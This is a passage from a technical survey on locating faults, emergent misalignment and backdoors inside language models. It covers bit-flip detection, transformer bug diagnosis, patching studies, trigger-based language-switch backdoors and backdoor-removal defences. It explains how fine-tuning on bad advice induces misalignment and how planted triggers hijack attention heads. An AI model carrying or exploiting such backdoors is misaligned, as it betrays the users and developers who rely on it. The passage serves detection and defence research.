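Even a correct report may name where the symptom appeared rather than its cause. In one example, the developer had chosen the wrong loss function, the formula that measures the network's errors during training, and had left out two activation functions. The tool pointed to the backward pass in the second layer, so the developer would still have had to work out that the loss function, which comes just before that step, was one of the causes.

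Hashemifar and colleagues describe a later tool, deepmufl, which makes deliberate changes, called mutations, to a trained model and observes how they affect its performance. It found 21 bugs that other tools had missed, but testing many mutated versions of a model takes a lot of computing time. Unlike activation patching, deepmufl has no reference run for comparison, and a part of the network can be sensitive to mutations simply because it is important rather than faulty.

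### Finding a flipped bit

A faulty memory chip can change a single bit of a stored weight. If software stores weights as whole numbers between −128 and 127, flipping the highest bit turns a 5 into −123. Cosmic radiation can cause such flips, and so can an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change.

Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, developed a way to find the damaged layer of a language model, which they call a block. If a clean copy of the model is available, the method works from coarse to fine:

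1. Run both models on the same inputs and measure how far their residual streams differ after each block.
2. Mark the first block where the difference exceeds what rounding errors can produce. Later jumps in the difference indicate further damaged blocks.
3. Within a marked block, find the part whose output differs most.
4. Compare checksums of the weight tables in that part, and compare individual weights only where the checksums differ.

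When the fault was in block 12 of Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the similarity between the two residual streams fell to 0.81 at that block. Inside the block, the outputs of one of the MLP's weight tables had a similarity of only 0.38, which showed where to search.

The method can rely on the first difference because everything before the damaged block computes exactly the same values in both models. PAL and FChain apply a similar idea to services by looking for the earliest anomaly. The comparison would be less useful for finding a backdoor in a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so the two models would usually begin to differ in the first layer.

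Karamat and colleagues calculate that, for a 16-block model, their search needs about 17 million comparisons of individual values instead of 1.9 billion. This count excludes running the two models, which requires reading nearly all their weights, so the practical saving is probably smaller.

Without a clean copy, BitFlipScope turns each block's contribution to the residual stream up and down. If $h$ is the stream before block $\ell$ and $F_\ell(h)$ is what the block normally adds, the modified model computes

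$$h + \alpha F_\ell(h)$$

The researchers used eight values of $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1.4. For each value, they measured the model's loss $L(\ell,\alpha)$ on 256 multiple-choice questions, where a lower loss means that the model gave the correct answers a higher probability. A block's sensitivity is the total change from the loss $L_0$ of the unmodified model:

$$S_\ell = \sum_\alpha |L(\ell,\alpha) - L_0|$$

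A block counts as damaged if its sensitivity exceeds the median of all the blocks by more than six times the usual spread. The researchers estimate this spread from the blocks' median distance to that median. They then switch the damaged block off and repeat the search, so that one severe fault can't hide a milder one.

This method found the damaged block in all eight single-fault tests, four in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. It also found both damaged blocks in each of two double-fault tests on the 3B model. In an undamaged copy of the 3B model, no block exceeded half the threshold.

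Increasing a damaged block's contribution made the model worse, and reducing it made the model better. The second effect is more informative, because reducing a healthy block's contribution shouldn't improve the model. But the sensitivity score adds up absolute changes, so it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. A healthy block that the model depends on heavily could therefore also get a high score.

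Switching off the damaged block restored much of the lost accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy had fallen from 61% to 3.2% and recovered to 51%. The larger model's had fallen from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%. Replacing the damaged weights with those from a clean copy restored full accuracy.

These faults were unusually severe because the researchers chose the bits with a method designed to attack models. A backdoor leaves the answers to ordinary questions unchanged, so on those questions the search without a clean copy would find nothing unusual. The search could only work on prompts that already contain the trigger, and it would have to measure harmfulness instead of loss. It would then weaken whole blocks to see whether the harmful answer disappears.

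### A dependency graph for transformer faults

DEFault++, the tool introduced in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), comes closest to using a service-style dependency graph inside a transformer. It diagnoses implementation mistakes that degrade a model without producing an error message.

One real fault occurred in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models. To save time, the library merged the query, key and value weights in each attention head into one set but left the old weights in place. A popular fine-tuning method then attached its updates to the old weights, which the model no longer used. Training appeared to run normally, but the model's behaviour didn't change.

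The Fault Propagation Graph shows the parts of a transformer and the routes by which a disturbance in one part can reach another. The table lists the main edges, which the researchers derived from the model's equations.

| From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | Queries, keys and values | The model computes all three from the token vectors |
| Queries and keys | Attention scores | Each score multiplies a query by a key |
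| Attention scores | Attention weights | A mask blocks forbidden positions, and the softmax turns scores into weights |
| Attention weights and values | Attention output | The output is a weighted sum of the values |
| Attention output | Residual stream | The model adds the output to the stream |
| Residual stream | MLP block | The block reads the normalized stream |
| Earlier residual stream | Later residual stream | Existing contents bypass the heads and the MLP block |
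| Stored keys and values | Later attention weights | Text-generating models reuse them for later tokens |

Faults can also spread backwards during training, because a wrong loss changes the updates to weights throughout the network. The graph used for diagnosis has no edges for this backward spread, but DEFault++ records the size of the gradients and updates instead.

### How DEFault++ reaches a diagnosis

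During fine-tuning, the tool measures properties of each kind of component, such as how widely attention spreads, how similar the queries and keys are, how large the MLP outputs are, and how much the weights change. It summarizes these measurements over layers and training time, which gives 1,600 numbers for encoders (models that read a whole text at once) and 1,705 for decoders (models that write from left to right).

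DEFault++ can identify the query, key and value weights as the faulty kind of component, but it can't identify which layer contains the fault, because it summarizes the layers together.

The measurements form 12 groups for encoders and 13 for decoders, most of which correspond to one kind of component. A small neural network turns each group into a vector of 32 numbers. The groups then exchange information along the edges of the graph, which machine-learning researchers call message passing. If $H$ contains the vectors of all the groups, one round computes

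$$H' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A H W)$$

The matrix $\hat A$ replaces each group's vector with the average of its own vector and those of its neighbours. The learned matrix $W$ then transforms this average, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. DEFault++ does this three times. The vector for the group of queries, keys and values can thus include evidence from the attention scores, the attention output and the residual stream. A fault in the query, key or value weights would disturb all three.

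Like a random walk on services, DEFault++ combines each node's evidence with that of its neighbours. The random walk uses a fixed rule and needs no examples, while DEFault++ learns from thousands of runs with known faults which combinations of measurements point to which component.

The tool then makes up to three decisions:

1. **Detection.** It classifies the run as faulty or correct, and stops if it finds no fault.
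2. **Category.** It assigns the fault to one of 11 categories for encoders or 12 for decoders, such as masking or residual connections.
3. **Root cause.** It compares the run with the average training example of each cause in that category and chooses the closest. For masking, the causes include a mask that the programmer generated wrongly and one that the model applied wrongly.

DEFault++ calculates the distance to each average by summing over the measurement groups, so it can also show which groups made the chosen cause a closer match than the next best one. This explains the tool's decision, but the researchers caution that it doesn't establish what caused the fault.

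### What the graph adds

To train and test DEFault++, the researchers built a benchmark of 5,556 labelled runs, half of them faulty. It covers nine tasks and seven models of 66 to 125 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2. They injected one fault at a time and fine-tuned each faulty model five times, alongside five clean versions with the same random seeds.

The benchmark includes a fault only if a statistical test showed that it made performance worse. With five pairs of runs, a fault passes this test only if the faulty model does worse in all five. About 82% of the injected encoder faults and 55% of the decoder faults passed. Creating the benchmark took 54,850 fine-tuning runs and about 27,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

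DEFault++ reached an F1 score of 0.826 for detecting faults in encoders and 0.909 in decoders. The best of four older tools scored 0.566 and 0.702. Half the runs are faulty, so labelling every run faulty would score 0.667. Seven of the eight scores for the older tools are below that, so these tools are a weak baseline.

A more useful comparison removes or changes the graph and leaves the rest of the tool unchanged. In the rewired version, each node keeps its number of connections, but the edges lead to random nodes. The table shows F1 scores for encoders first, then decoders.

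| Graph | Detection | Category | Root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.826 / 0.909 | 0.850 / 0.868 | 0.851 / 0.867 |
| Rewired | 0.790 / 0.894 | 0.770 / 0.807 | 0.820 / 0.838 |
| Random | 0.786 / 0.892 | 0.754 / 0.796 | 0.816 / 0.835 |
| None | 0.782 / 0.890 | 0.742 / 0.788 | 0.812 / 0.833 |

The graph helps most with finding the category. Without it, the score falls from 0.850 to 0.742 in encoders and from 0.868 to 0.788 in decoders. A rewired graph recovers only about a quarter of this loss, so most of the benefit depends on connecting the right components. This is better evidence for a dependency graph than most of the microservice comparisons, in which graphs learned from data often did little better than guessing.

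The researchers describe these edges as plausible paths for faults, but say the experiment can't establish that faults actually travel along them. The graph also doesn't show how strongly a disturbance passes along each edge.

The root-cause scores may be too high. Under the stated rule, a diagnosis is correct only if its category is also correct. For MLP faults in decoders, about a third of the category predictions were wrong, yet the reported root-cause precision is 1.000. The root-cause figures therefore probably leave out runs that DEFault++ put in the wrong category.

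The tests kept each combination of model and task entirely in either the training or the test data, but both sets contained the same models, paired with different tasks, and the same kinds of injected fault. The scores therefore don't show how well DEFault++ would recognize a new kind of fault or work on a model that wasn't in its training data.

### Real bugs and human developers

The researchers also collected 20 real transformer bugs from public code projects and could reproduce 11. DEFault++ detected 8 of them and put all 8 in the right category, but found the right cause for only 4. It recognized the Diffusers bug because the weights in use received almost no updates.

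In the first of the three failures, the program crashed before DEFault++ could take measurements. The second involved how the software arranges data in memory, which DEFault++ doesn't measure. The third appeared only when the model reused stored keys and values while generating text, but DEFault++ takes measurements during fine-tuning. The study doesn't report how often the tool raised a false alarm on the repaired versions.

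In a separate study, 21 people with transformer experience each chose repairs for four bugs. They saw the tool's diagnosis for two and only the usual logs and outputs for the other two. They chose correctly 83.3% of the time with the diagnosis and 57.1% of the time without it.

The diagnosis helped even when it was partly wrong. In three of the four cases, DEFault++ named the right category but the wrong cause. One of these was a bug in how a model calculated the distance between tokens. With the diagnosis, 10 of 12 participants chose the right repair, compared with 4 of 9 without it. But the category was right in all four cases, so the study can't show how badly a wrong category would mislead people. The researchers treat the difference as an estimate and didn't test its statistical significance.

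### From implementation bugs to unsafe behaviour

The faults in the benchmark are mistakes in the computation or damage to the weights, each injected on its own and measured during fine-tuning. None is a backdoor, a loss of refusal or any other unsafe behaviour. When someone fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples, the attention scores and gradients may look normal.

The benchmark's rule for choosing faults would also exclude a well-made backdoor, because it keeps only changes that consistently reduce performance on the test set, and a backdoor should have no effect on that performance unless the trigger appears. Adapting the benchmark would require test prompts with triggers and a measure of harmful answers.

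It would also require a label for each backdoor's location. For an implementation bug, the label is the component the researchers altered. Poisoned fine-tuning changes many components at once, and the one that counts as the origin of a behaviour can differ under each of the five standards. This is one reason attempts to locate misalignment and backdoors have mostly used other methods.

Another obstacle is that DEFault++ needs measurements from the training run. A company that fine-tunes its own model can record them, but someone who downloads a finished model usually can't. If an attacker trained the model, the user would have only its weights and behaviour to examine.

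## Attempts to locate misalignment and backdoors inside models

Most attempts to locate misalignment and backdoors use some form of patching, which, unlike DEFault++, needs only a finished model. Researchers studying misalignment usually compare a fine-tuned model with its base model on the same prompt, while those studying backdoors often compare prompts with and without the trigger in a single model.

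### Misalignment that came back

Misalignment that spreads from narrow fine-tuning is usually called emergent misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) produced it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. The share of misaligned answers on 29 test prompts unrelated to finance rose from 0% to 40%.

One attempt to prevent misalignment during fine-tuning restrained 20 features at layer 20 of a 32-layer model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a residual-stream vector into many parts, most of them inactive. A penalty during fine-tuning discouraged the 20 features from moving away from the base model's values in the direction linked to misalignment. Averaged over six subjects, this reduced misalignment by 93% and increased incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points.

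Misalignment returned with longer training despite the penalty. The researchers examined a model that gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time after two passes through the data. They ran this model and the base model on the same prompts and patched the base model's residual stream into the misaligned model.

One test patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time, and then let the model answer without further changes. Patches before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patches at layer 20 or later. The other test patched layer 20 at every token the model generated. Misalignment fell from about 32% to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals.

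Both tests apply the removal standard of origin, and neither identifies a single component. The residual stream at layer 20 contains everything the earlier layers have written at that position, so the second test in effect runs the base model's first 20 layers and the misaligned model's last 12 on each new token. This narrows the search only to the first 20 layers, which are more than half the network.

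The prompt test has the same weakness as Labiosa and colleagues' layer comparison: patching an early layer changes more of the network than patching a late one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call the result "weak but consistent evidence".

A training experiment gives a clearer result under the changed-weights standard. When the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and fine-tuned only the first 20, misalignment still returned, so changes to those 20 layers are enough to produce it.

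### Attention heads that three misaligned models share

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, searched for individual attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct three times, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, and ranked the heads of each model as follows:

1. Take an aligned and a misaligned answer to each of 50 prompts, and average the difference between the residual streams as the model processes them. This gives a misalignment direction $v$ for each layer.
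2. Give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same prompt, and replace one head's output in the base model with its output from the fine-tuned one.
3. Measure how far this turns the base model's residual stream at layer 23 towards $v$.
4. Average over the prompts and keep the five heads with the largest effect.

If $h$ is the residual stream at the last prompt token, the score of head $H$ on one prompt is

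$$R(H) = \cos(h_{\text{patched}}, v) - \cos(h_{\text{base}}, v)$$

Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, ranked in the top five for all three models. Three random sets of five from the 368 candidate heads would share about 0.001 heads on average. But some agreement was likely, because the models had the same base and the researchers derived all three directions from the same pairs of answers, which the medical model had written.

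They then reversed the intervention, replacing the five heads' outputs with the base model's while each fine-tuned model wrote its answers. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers across nine prompts, with 16 answers per prompt.

| Fine-tuned on | No change | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
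| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads contribute to the misalignment, but other components must too, since 11% to 23% of answers stayed misaligned. With only nine prompts, the size of the effect is uncertain. In the medical model, the advantage over random heads could be from about 2 to 20 percentage points.

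As a control, Haseeb and Tahir took a model fine-tuned on harmless medical advice and replaced the outputs of the medical model's five heads with those from the base model. They measured the model's preference for misaligned answers as the average log probability per token of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. This preference hardly changed, going from −0.151 to −0.147. The result is consistent with the heads' effect being specific to harmful fine-tuning, but harmless fine-tuning may have changed these heads so little that restoring their base outputs couldn't have had much effect.

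Finally, they moved the three shared heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another. If $S_{\text{own}}$ is the preference with the model's own head outputs, $S_{\text{base}}$ the preference with the base model's and $S_{\text{donor}}$ the preference with another misaligned model's, the recovered share is

$$\frac{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

The average share ranged from 0.59, for medical outputs in the finance model, to 1.19, for sports outputs in the medical model. The heads therefore have similar but modest effects in all three models. Replacing the three heads with their base versions lowered the preference by 0.06 to 0.12, whereas fine-tuning had raised it by about 0.29 on a different set of ten prompts.

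Haseeb and Tahir chose layer 23 because the direction was easy to trace there, and they caution that misalignment may first arise elsewhere. The shared heads may only pass it on. Sun and colleagues' Weight Patching method could test whether this is so.

### Which tokens carry the misalignment

Patching can also show where in the text a behaviour arises. As a model generates text, its attention heads use stored vectors, called keys and values, that were computed from earlier tokens. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) moved these stored vectors, the KV cache, between fine-tuned models and their base models. If the base model gives misaligned answers when it uses the fine-tuned model's cache, the altered processing of earlier tokens is enough to cause those answers.

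The experiments covered 12 behaviours in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model never did so by itself, but did so 4.8% of the time when given the fine-tuned model's complete cache. Giving the fine-tuned models the base model's cache removed most of their misalignment. However, skills such as extracting records from text generally did not transfer with the cache, so they depend mainly on the weights in use while the model writes.

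When Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time, the model's predictions shifted suddenly at a few positions, mostly in the standard system prompt and among the formatting markers around the user's question, especially at the last token before the answer. These tokens were identical in every training example, so fine-tuning may have attached the behaviour to the parts of the input that never varied.

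This measurement compares predictions token by token, so its results may not match the rate of misaligned answers. The models seemed to rely less on the cache with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning. The method tests whether positions in the text are sufficient for the effect and what happens when they are removed, but it doesn't identify the layer whose altered weights filled the cache.

### Preference training and a middle layer

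In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) looked for the effects of preference training by comparing Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 prompts, each with one answer that people had preferred and one they had rejected. Chaudhury replaced one layer's output in the base model with that layer's output in the tuned model and measured how much this raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

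Patches in the middle layers had the largest effect. Chaudhury also fitted a regression to predict this gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 of the 16 kept a nonzero coefficient.

The regression is weak evidence for a single location. The coefficient for layer 8 is −0.18, so a larger difference at that layer went with a smaller gain. LASSO, the regression method, also tends to keep one of several closely related predictors and drop the rest, and neighbouring layers usually change together.

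In a reverse test, putting the base model's activations into the tuned model changed little, which casts more doubt on the idea of a bottleneck. If the tuned model depended on one middle layer, restoring that layer's base-model values should have weakened its preference for the better answers. The middle layers could add the behaviour to the base model, but the experiment did not show that the tuned model needs any one of them. Chaudhury also describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, so this pair of models can't isolate the effect of preference training.

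### Backdoors that use working parts

The Gaperon models are English-French language models with harmless backdoors that their developers planted during pre-training. A three-word Latin phrase makes them continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes them switch to German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied these backdoors in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

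For the reference runs, they replaced the trigger with fake Latin phrases of the same length. They then patched each attention head's average output from runs with the real trigger into the reference runs, and measured how much the log probability of the first French or German token increased. To find the heads that normally control the output language, they repeated this with French or German text as the source and English text as the reference.

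They compared the ten strongest heads in each set using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning that three to six of the ten heads were the same. Random sets would average below 0.01. The head that overlapped most also produced similar outputs in both situations. The cosine similarity between its output after a trigger and its output in ordinary text of the same language was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of six cases, and 0.13 in the other.

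Where the behaviour originates again depends on what counts as the origin. Patching whole layers showed that information about the trigger appears within the first 7.5% to 25% of the network's depth. These early layers are the origin if the term means the first place where the decisive feature exists. The heads that can add the language switch to a reference run are mostly in later layers. The model must have learned from the poisoned text to recognize the Latin phrase, but it seems to carry out the switch with heads it already used for French and German.

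This makes the late heads a hard case for any method that searches for a broken part. Suppose someone sends a web shop's payment service a forged refund order in the correct format. The service pays out with normal latency and no errors, and replacing it with a fresh copy wouldn't prevent the next fraud. Likewise, the language heads look unusual after the trigger when compared with English text, but they would look just as unusual in any legitimate French conversation. They look largely normal by the standards of French text.

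Searching for changed weights doesn't help much either, because the backdoor dates from pre-training and there is no finished base model without it to compare against. Removing the heads may stop the switch, but it may also damage the model's ordinary French or German. A repair would have to break the connection between the phrase and the heads.

Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in ordinary German. For French, the effect was close to zero in the two larger models, so removal alone would have missed the French heads. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that other components can take over.

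### A defence that looks for anomalous heads

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, came closest to diagnosing a language model the way operators diagnose services. They noticed that when a backdoored model's input contains the trigger, many attention heads concentrate on the same tokens. A defender can look for this pattern without knowing the trigger.

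To measure it, they compared the attention patterns of pairs of heads. In Llama2-7B with one common type of backdoor, the most similar 1% of pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.915 on clean text and 0.992 on text with the trigger. Two other types of backdoor showed similar increases.

Healthy heads can also resemble one another, so Jin and colleagues combined similarity with a measure of importance. If $c_h$ is head $h$'s highest similarity to any other head and $G_h$ is its importance, the safety score is

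$$S_h = 1 - \left[\alpha\, c_h + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{G_h}{\max_j G_j}\right]$$

A head is suspicious if its score falls below a threshold $\tau$, and safe if it exceeds $1-\tau$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.2$, for example, a head with a similarity of 0.98 and 80% of the maximum importance scores 0.11 and is suspicious. A head with the same similarity but only 10% of the maximum importance scores 0.46, so it is neither suspicious nor safe.

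The importance $G_h$ is the absolute value of the product of the head's output and the gradient of the model's loss. Attribution patching would predict an effect of this size from setting the head's output to zero. Even this defence therefore doesn't rely on an anomaly score alone.

After finding the suspicious heads, the method trains their attention patterns to resemble the average pattern of the safe heads. It then fine-tunes the model on a small amount of clean text, with a lower learning rate for the suspicious heads. Across several attacks on BERT, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, the attack success rate fell from 76–99.7% to 9–30%. Fine-tuning without changing the attention patterns left it at 31–69%.

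The defence worked better on backdoors that make a model refuse a request than on those that change the sentiment of an answer. With the defence in place, 9% to 15% of refusal attacks still succeeded, compared with 17% to 26% of sentiment attacks. Jin and colleagues suggest that a change of sentiment affects words throughout the answer without concentrating attention in the same way.

These results are good evidence that the defence works, but weaker evidence that it finds where a backdoor starts. Heads that attend to the trigger together may be responding to a signal from earlier layers, like services slowed by a fault elsewhere. A successful repair doesn't show that the backdoor starts in the repaired heads, because Wang and Veitch found that edits to random heads can work as well as edits to selected ones. Jin and colleagues' main comparisons leave out one repair step at a time, but don't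 test the full repair on random heads.

Lasnier and colleagues argue that defences based on unusual activations can miss backdoors that use a model's normal parts. Jin and colleagues' signal might avoid part of this problem, since heads that each behave normally could still converge on the same tokens. A test on the Gaperon models could show whether they do. Jin and colleagues' defence also works only when the input contains the trigger, because clean text produces no unusual similarity between heads.

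### Concentrated or spread out

Evidence is mixed on how many of a model's components contribute to safety. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed causal studies of language-model security and ran their own tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They concluded that safety-related effects are concentrated in early to middle layers and in 1% to 2% of neurons.

The percentage depends partly on how Zhao and colleagues counted. They classified a neuron as safety-related if its statistical score was more than 2.5 standard deviations from zero. In any normal distribution, about 1.2% of values are that extreme. In their two example layers of Llama2-7B, 1.88% and 0.88% of neurons met this threshold, so the method might have found a similar share even if safety were spread over many more neurons. They also found that the selected neurons accounted for only part of the models' safety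 behaviour, which they attribute to redundancy between overlapping groups of neurons.

A common test for backdoors is to remove one attention head at a time and measure how much less often the trigger works. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a score that averages this effect over many prompts. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct where disrupting a single head reduced the success of various triggers by 38% to 60%.

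Such large effects don't show that one head contains half the backdoor, because effects measured separately can add up to more than 100%. In the "copper lantern" backdoor, removing any one of the three components stops the harmful answer, so their effects add up to 300%. By contrast, *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports that no single head had an effect above 0.03 for a backdoor in models that reason in vectors instead of words, compared with 0.90 for backdoors tied to tokens.

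Emergent misalignment seems to lie between these extremes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked different numbers of features and found that misalignment dropped sharply at about 13. The last three features added before the drop had little effect when blocked alone, so the drop depended on the whole group. Misalignment returned during training even with the original 20 features blocked. They then found other features in the same layer that could influence it, and blocking these as well kept misalignment lower.

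A behaviour can depend on a small share of a network and still be spread across several places. Even if a ranking correctly identifies the most important component, that may not be enough for a developer to fix the behaviour.

### Features that react and features that control

Two of the studies allow a more direct comparison between anomaly-based and intervention-based searches. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose their 20 features from about 131,000. They first measured how much each feature's average activation differed between the base model and the misaligned one, and kept the 250 features with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases. They then intervened on these 500 candidates to find features that could both induce misalignment in the base model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

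Blocking 20 random features during fine-tuning did not reduce misalignment. Blocking the 20 that had changed most reduced it somewhat, and blocking the 20 that ranked highest in the intervention tests reduced it much more. The size of a change therefore helped narrow the search but was a poor guide to the final choice. An important feature that changed little would have been excluded before the intervention tests.

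Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, made a similar comparison for the Gaperon backdoors. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual streams of the two smaller models, and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. The translation requests helped exclude features that respond to any switch of language.

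At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three places contained features that detected the French trigger with a perfect or nearly perfect F1 score. But one attention feature with a perfect score had almost no influence. Adding candidate features from the same autoencoder to ordinary prompts produced French responses at most 1% of the time, and removing them from triggered prompts did not reduce the switch to French. In the residual stream, adding a feature produced French responses to 89% of ordinary prompts, and removing the selected features reduced the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82% to 3%.

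In the smaller model, detection and control differed even between layers. The table shows the best result for each measure, so the figures in a row may come from different autoencoders.

| Trigger and layer | Detection (F1) | Fall in language switching after removal | Language switching after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 8 | 0.87 | 5 points | 98% |
| French, layer 12 | 0.22 | 2 points | 28% |
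| German, layer 8 | 0.85 | 4 points | 24% |
| German, layer 12 | 0.25 | 86 points | 4% |

The best detector of the German trigger was at layer 8, but removal there did almost nothing, whereas removal at layer 12 nearly stopped the switch. However, an intervention can also fail because the tool is poor. With residual-stream autoencoders trained on text containing more triggers, removing French features at layer 8 reduced switching by at least 80 points.

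Some features only reflect a decision the model has already made. After the last layer of the larger model, the best French feature was active on almost all triggered prompts, but also on many prompts without the trigger. Removing the selected features there did not reduce the rate of switching to French, which went from 71% to 77%. A gradient-based test had suggested that the top features caused the switch, so a fast estimate would have been misleading here too.

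In both studies, intervention was better at identifying what controlled the behaviour, but it required the behaviour to be known already and a suitable reference to be available. Antoun and colleagues imitated an auditor who doesn't know the trigger by training autoencoders on text without it. At layer 15 of the larger model, adding a single feature could make it switch to French or German on over 90% of ordinary prompts. But when the team replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without removing any features, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did.

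These autoencoders captured how the model switches language but lost the signal from the trigger. The researchers also used triggered prompts to select the features, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could not do.

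## Testing a localization method on planted faults

In most studies of misalignment and backdoors, researchers don't know in advance which components the training made responsible, so they can't check whether a method has found the right location. A successful repair at that location doesn't prove it is the right one, because repairs at random places can also work. Agreement between methods doesn't prove it either, because two methods can share an error.

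To test a localization method on a planted fault, researchers choose a place in the network before training, confine the change to that place, and then check whether the method finds it. They can fine-tune a few chosen weights, train a small adapter on one layer, or prune one block by setting some of its weights to zero. They then know where the weights changed, but the behaviour may take effect elsewhere.

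### Sentences written into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, carried out an early direct test, the INJ benchmark. They took 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training text was older, so the models could not have memorized these sentences. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model and proceeded as follows:

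1. Choose 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons at random from all layers.
2. Fine-tune only the output weights of these neurons until the model has memorized the sentence.
3. Let each localization method name a fixed share of the neurons in every layer.
4. Calculate recall, the share of the chosen neurons that the method named.

The study compared five methods. Activations ranks neurons by how active they are on the sentence. Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model reproduces the sentence. Integrated Gradients estimates a similar effect from gradients. Slimming and Hard Concrete, which come from network pruning, give each neuron a setting and adjust all the settings together so that the model can still reproduce the sentence with as few neurons as possible.

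The table shows recall in percent when the researchers changed 0.1% of the neurons and each method named 0.1%.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
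| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All five methods did far better than chance. Chang and colleagues think the two pruning methods did best because they evaluate many neurons together, while the others score each neuron separately. The Activations method came last overall but beat integrated gradients on the Pythia models in this table. Of the five, it most resembles ranking services by anomaly score, although it doesn't use a reference run.

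The benchmark doesn't test whether a method can find the right layers, because the neurons chosen for the planted faults were spread evenly across layers and every method had to select the same share of neurons from each layer. Overall recall was lower when the methods could distribute their selections freely.

The test would also be trivial for anyone with the original model. Only the chosen neurons' weights had changed, so subtracting one model's weights from the other's would reveal all of those neurons. Weight Patching uses two models, so a fair test of it needs harmless changes elsewhere in the network.

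Chang and colleagues' second benchmark, DEL, uses text that the models memorized during ordinary training, so the neurons that store it are not known in advance. The researchers switch off the neurons that each method selects for a passage. If the method is good, the model should forget that passage but not others. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete ranked highest lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and by 14.7 points on other memorized passages. With integrated gradients, the figures were 32.3 and 4.9 points.

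The two benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order overall, but not in every model. In Pythia-6.9B, Activations found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients did, but removing the neurons chosen by integrated gradients had a larger effect on the target passage. A method that finds more of the changed weights can therefore still be worse at finding the neurons whose removal most affects the passage.

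### Planted weights among other changes

*LACUNA* also planted information in known weights, but did so while the rest of the model was being trained too. The researchers continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights eligible for planting. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight.

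A classifier trained to tell the planted weights from the rest, using the weights alone, reached an F1 score of 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing. A localization method could therefore hardly succeed just by looking for unusual values.

The researchers then tested methods meant to make a model forget chosen information, and recorded which weights each method changed. They measured the probability that a planted weight would score higher than one outside the planted set, where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, reached 0.515. A method that was given the planted locations in advance and changed only those weights reached 0.915.

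SimNPO still suppressed the email addresses almost as well as the method that was given the locations. If the researchers hadn't known where the information was, this success would have looked like good evidence of localization.

The low score is weaker evidence about whether patching can find a faulty layer, because SimNPO is designed to change the model's answers rather than locate a fault, and *LACUNA* plants the fault in individual weights scattered across the network. A test for fault localization should plant the fault in a component that the methods can identify, such as one attention head or MLP block.

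### A sharp repair peak and a broad one

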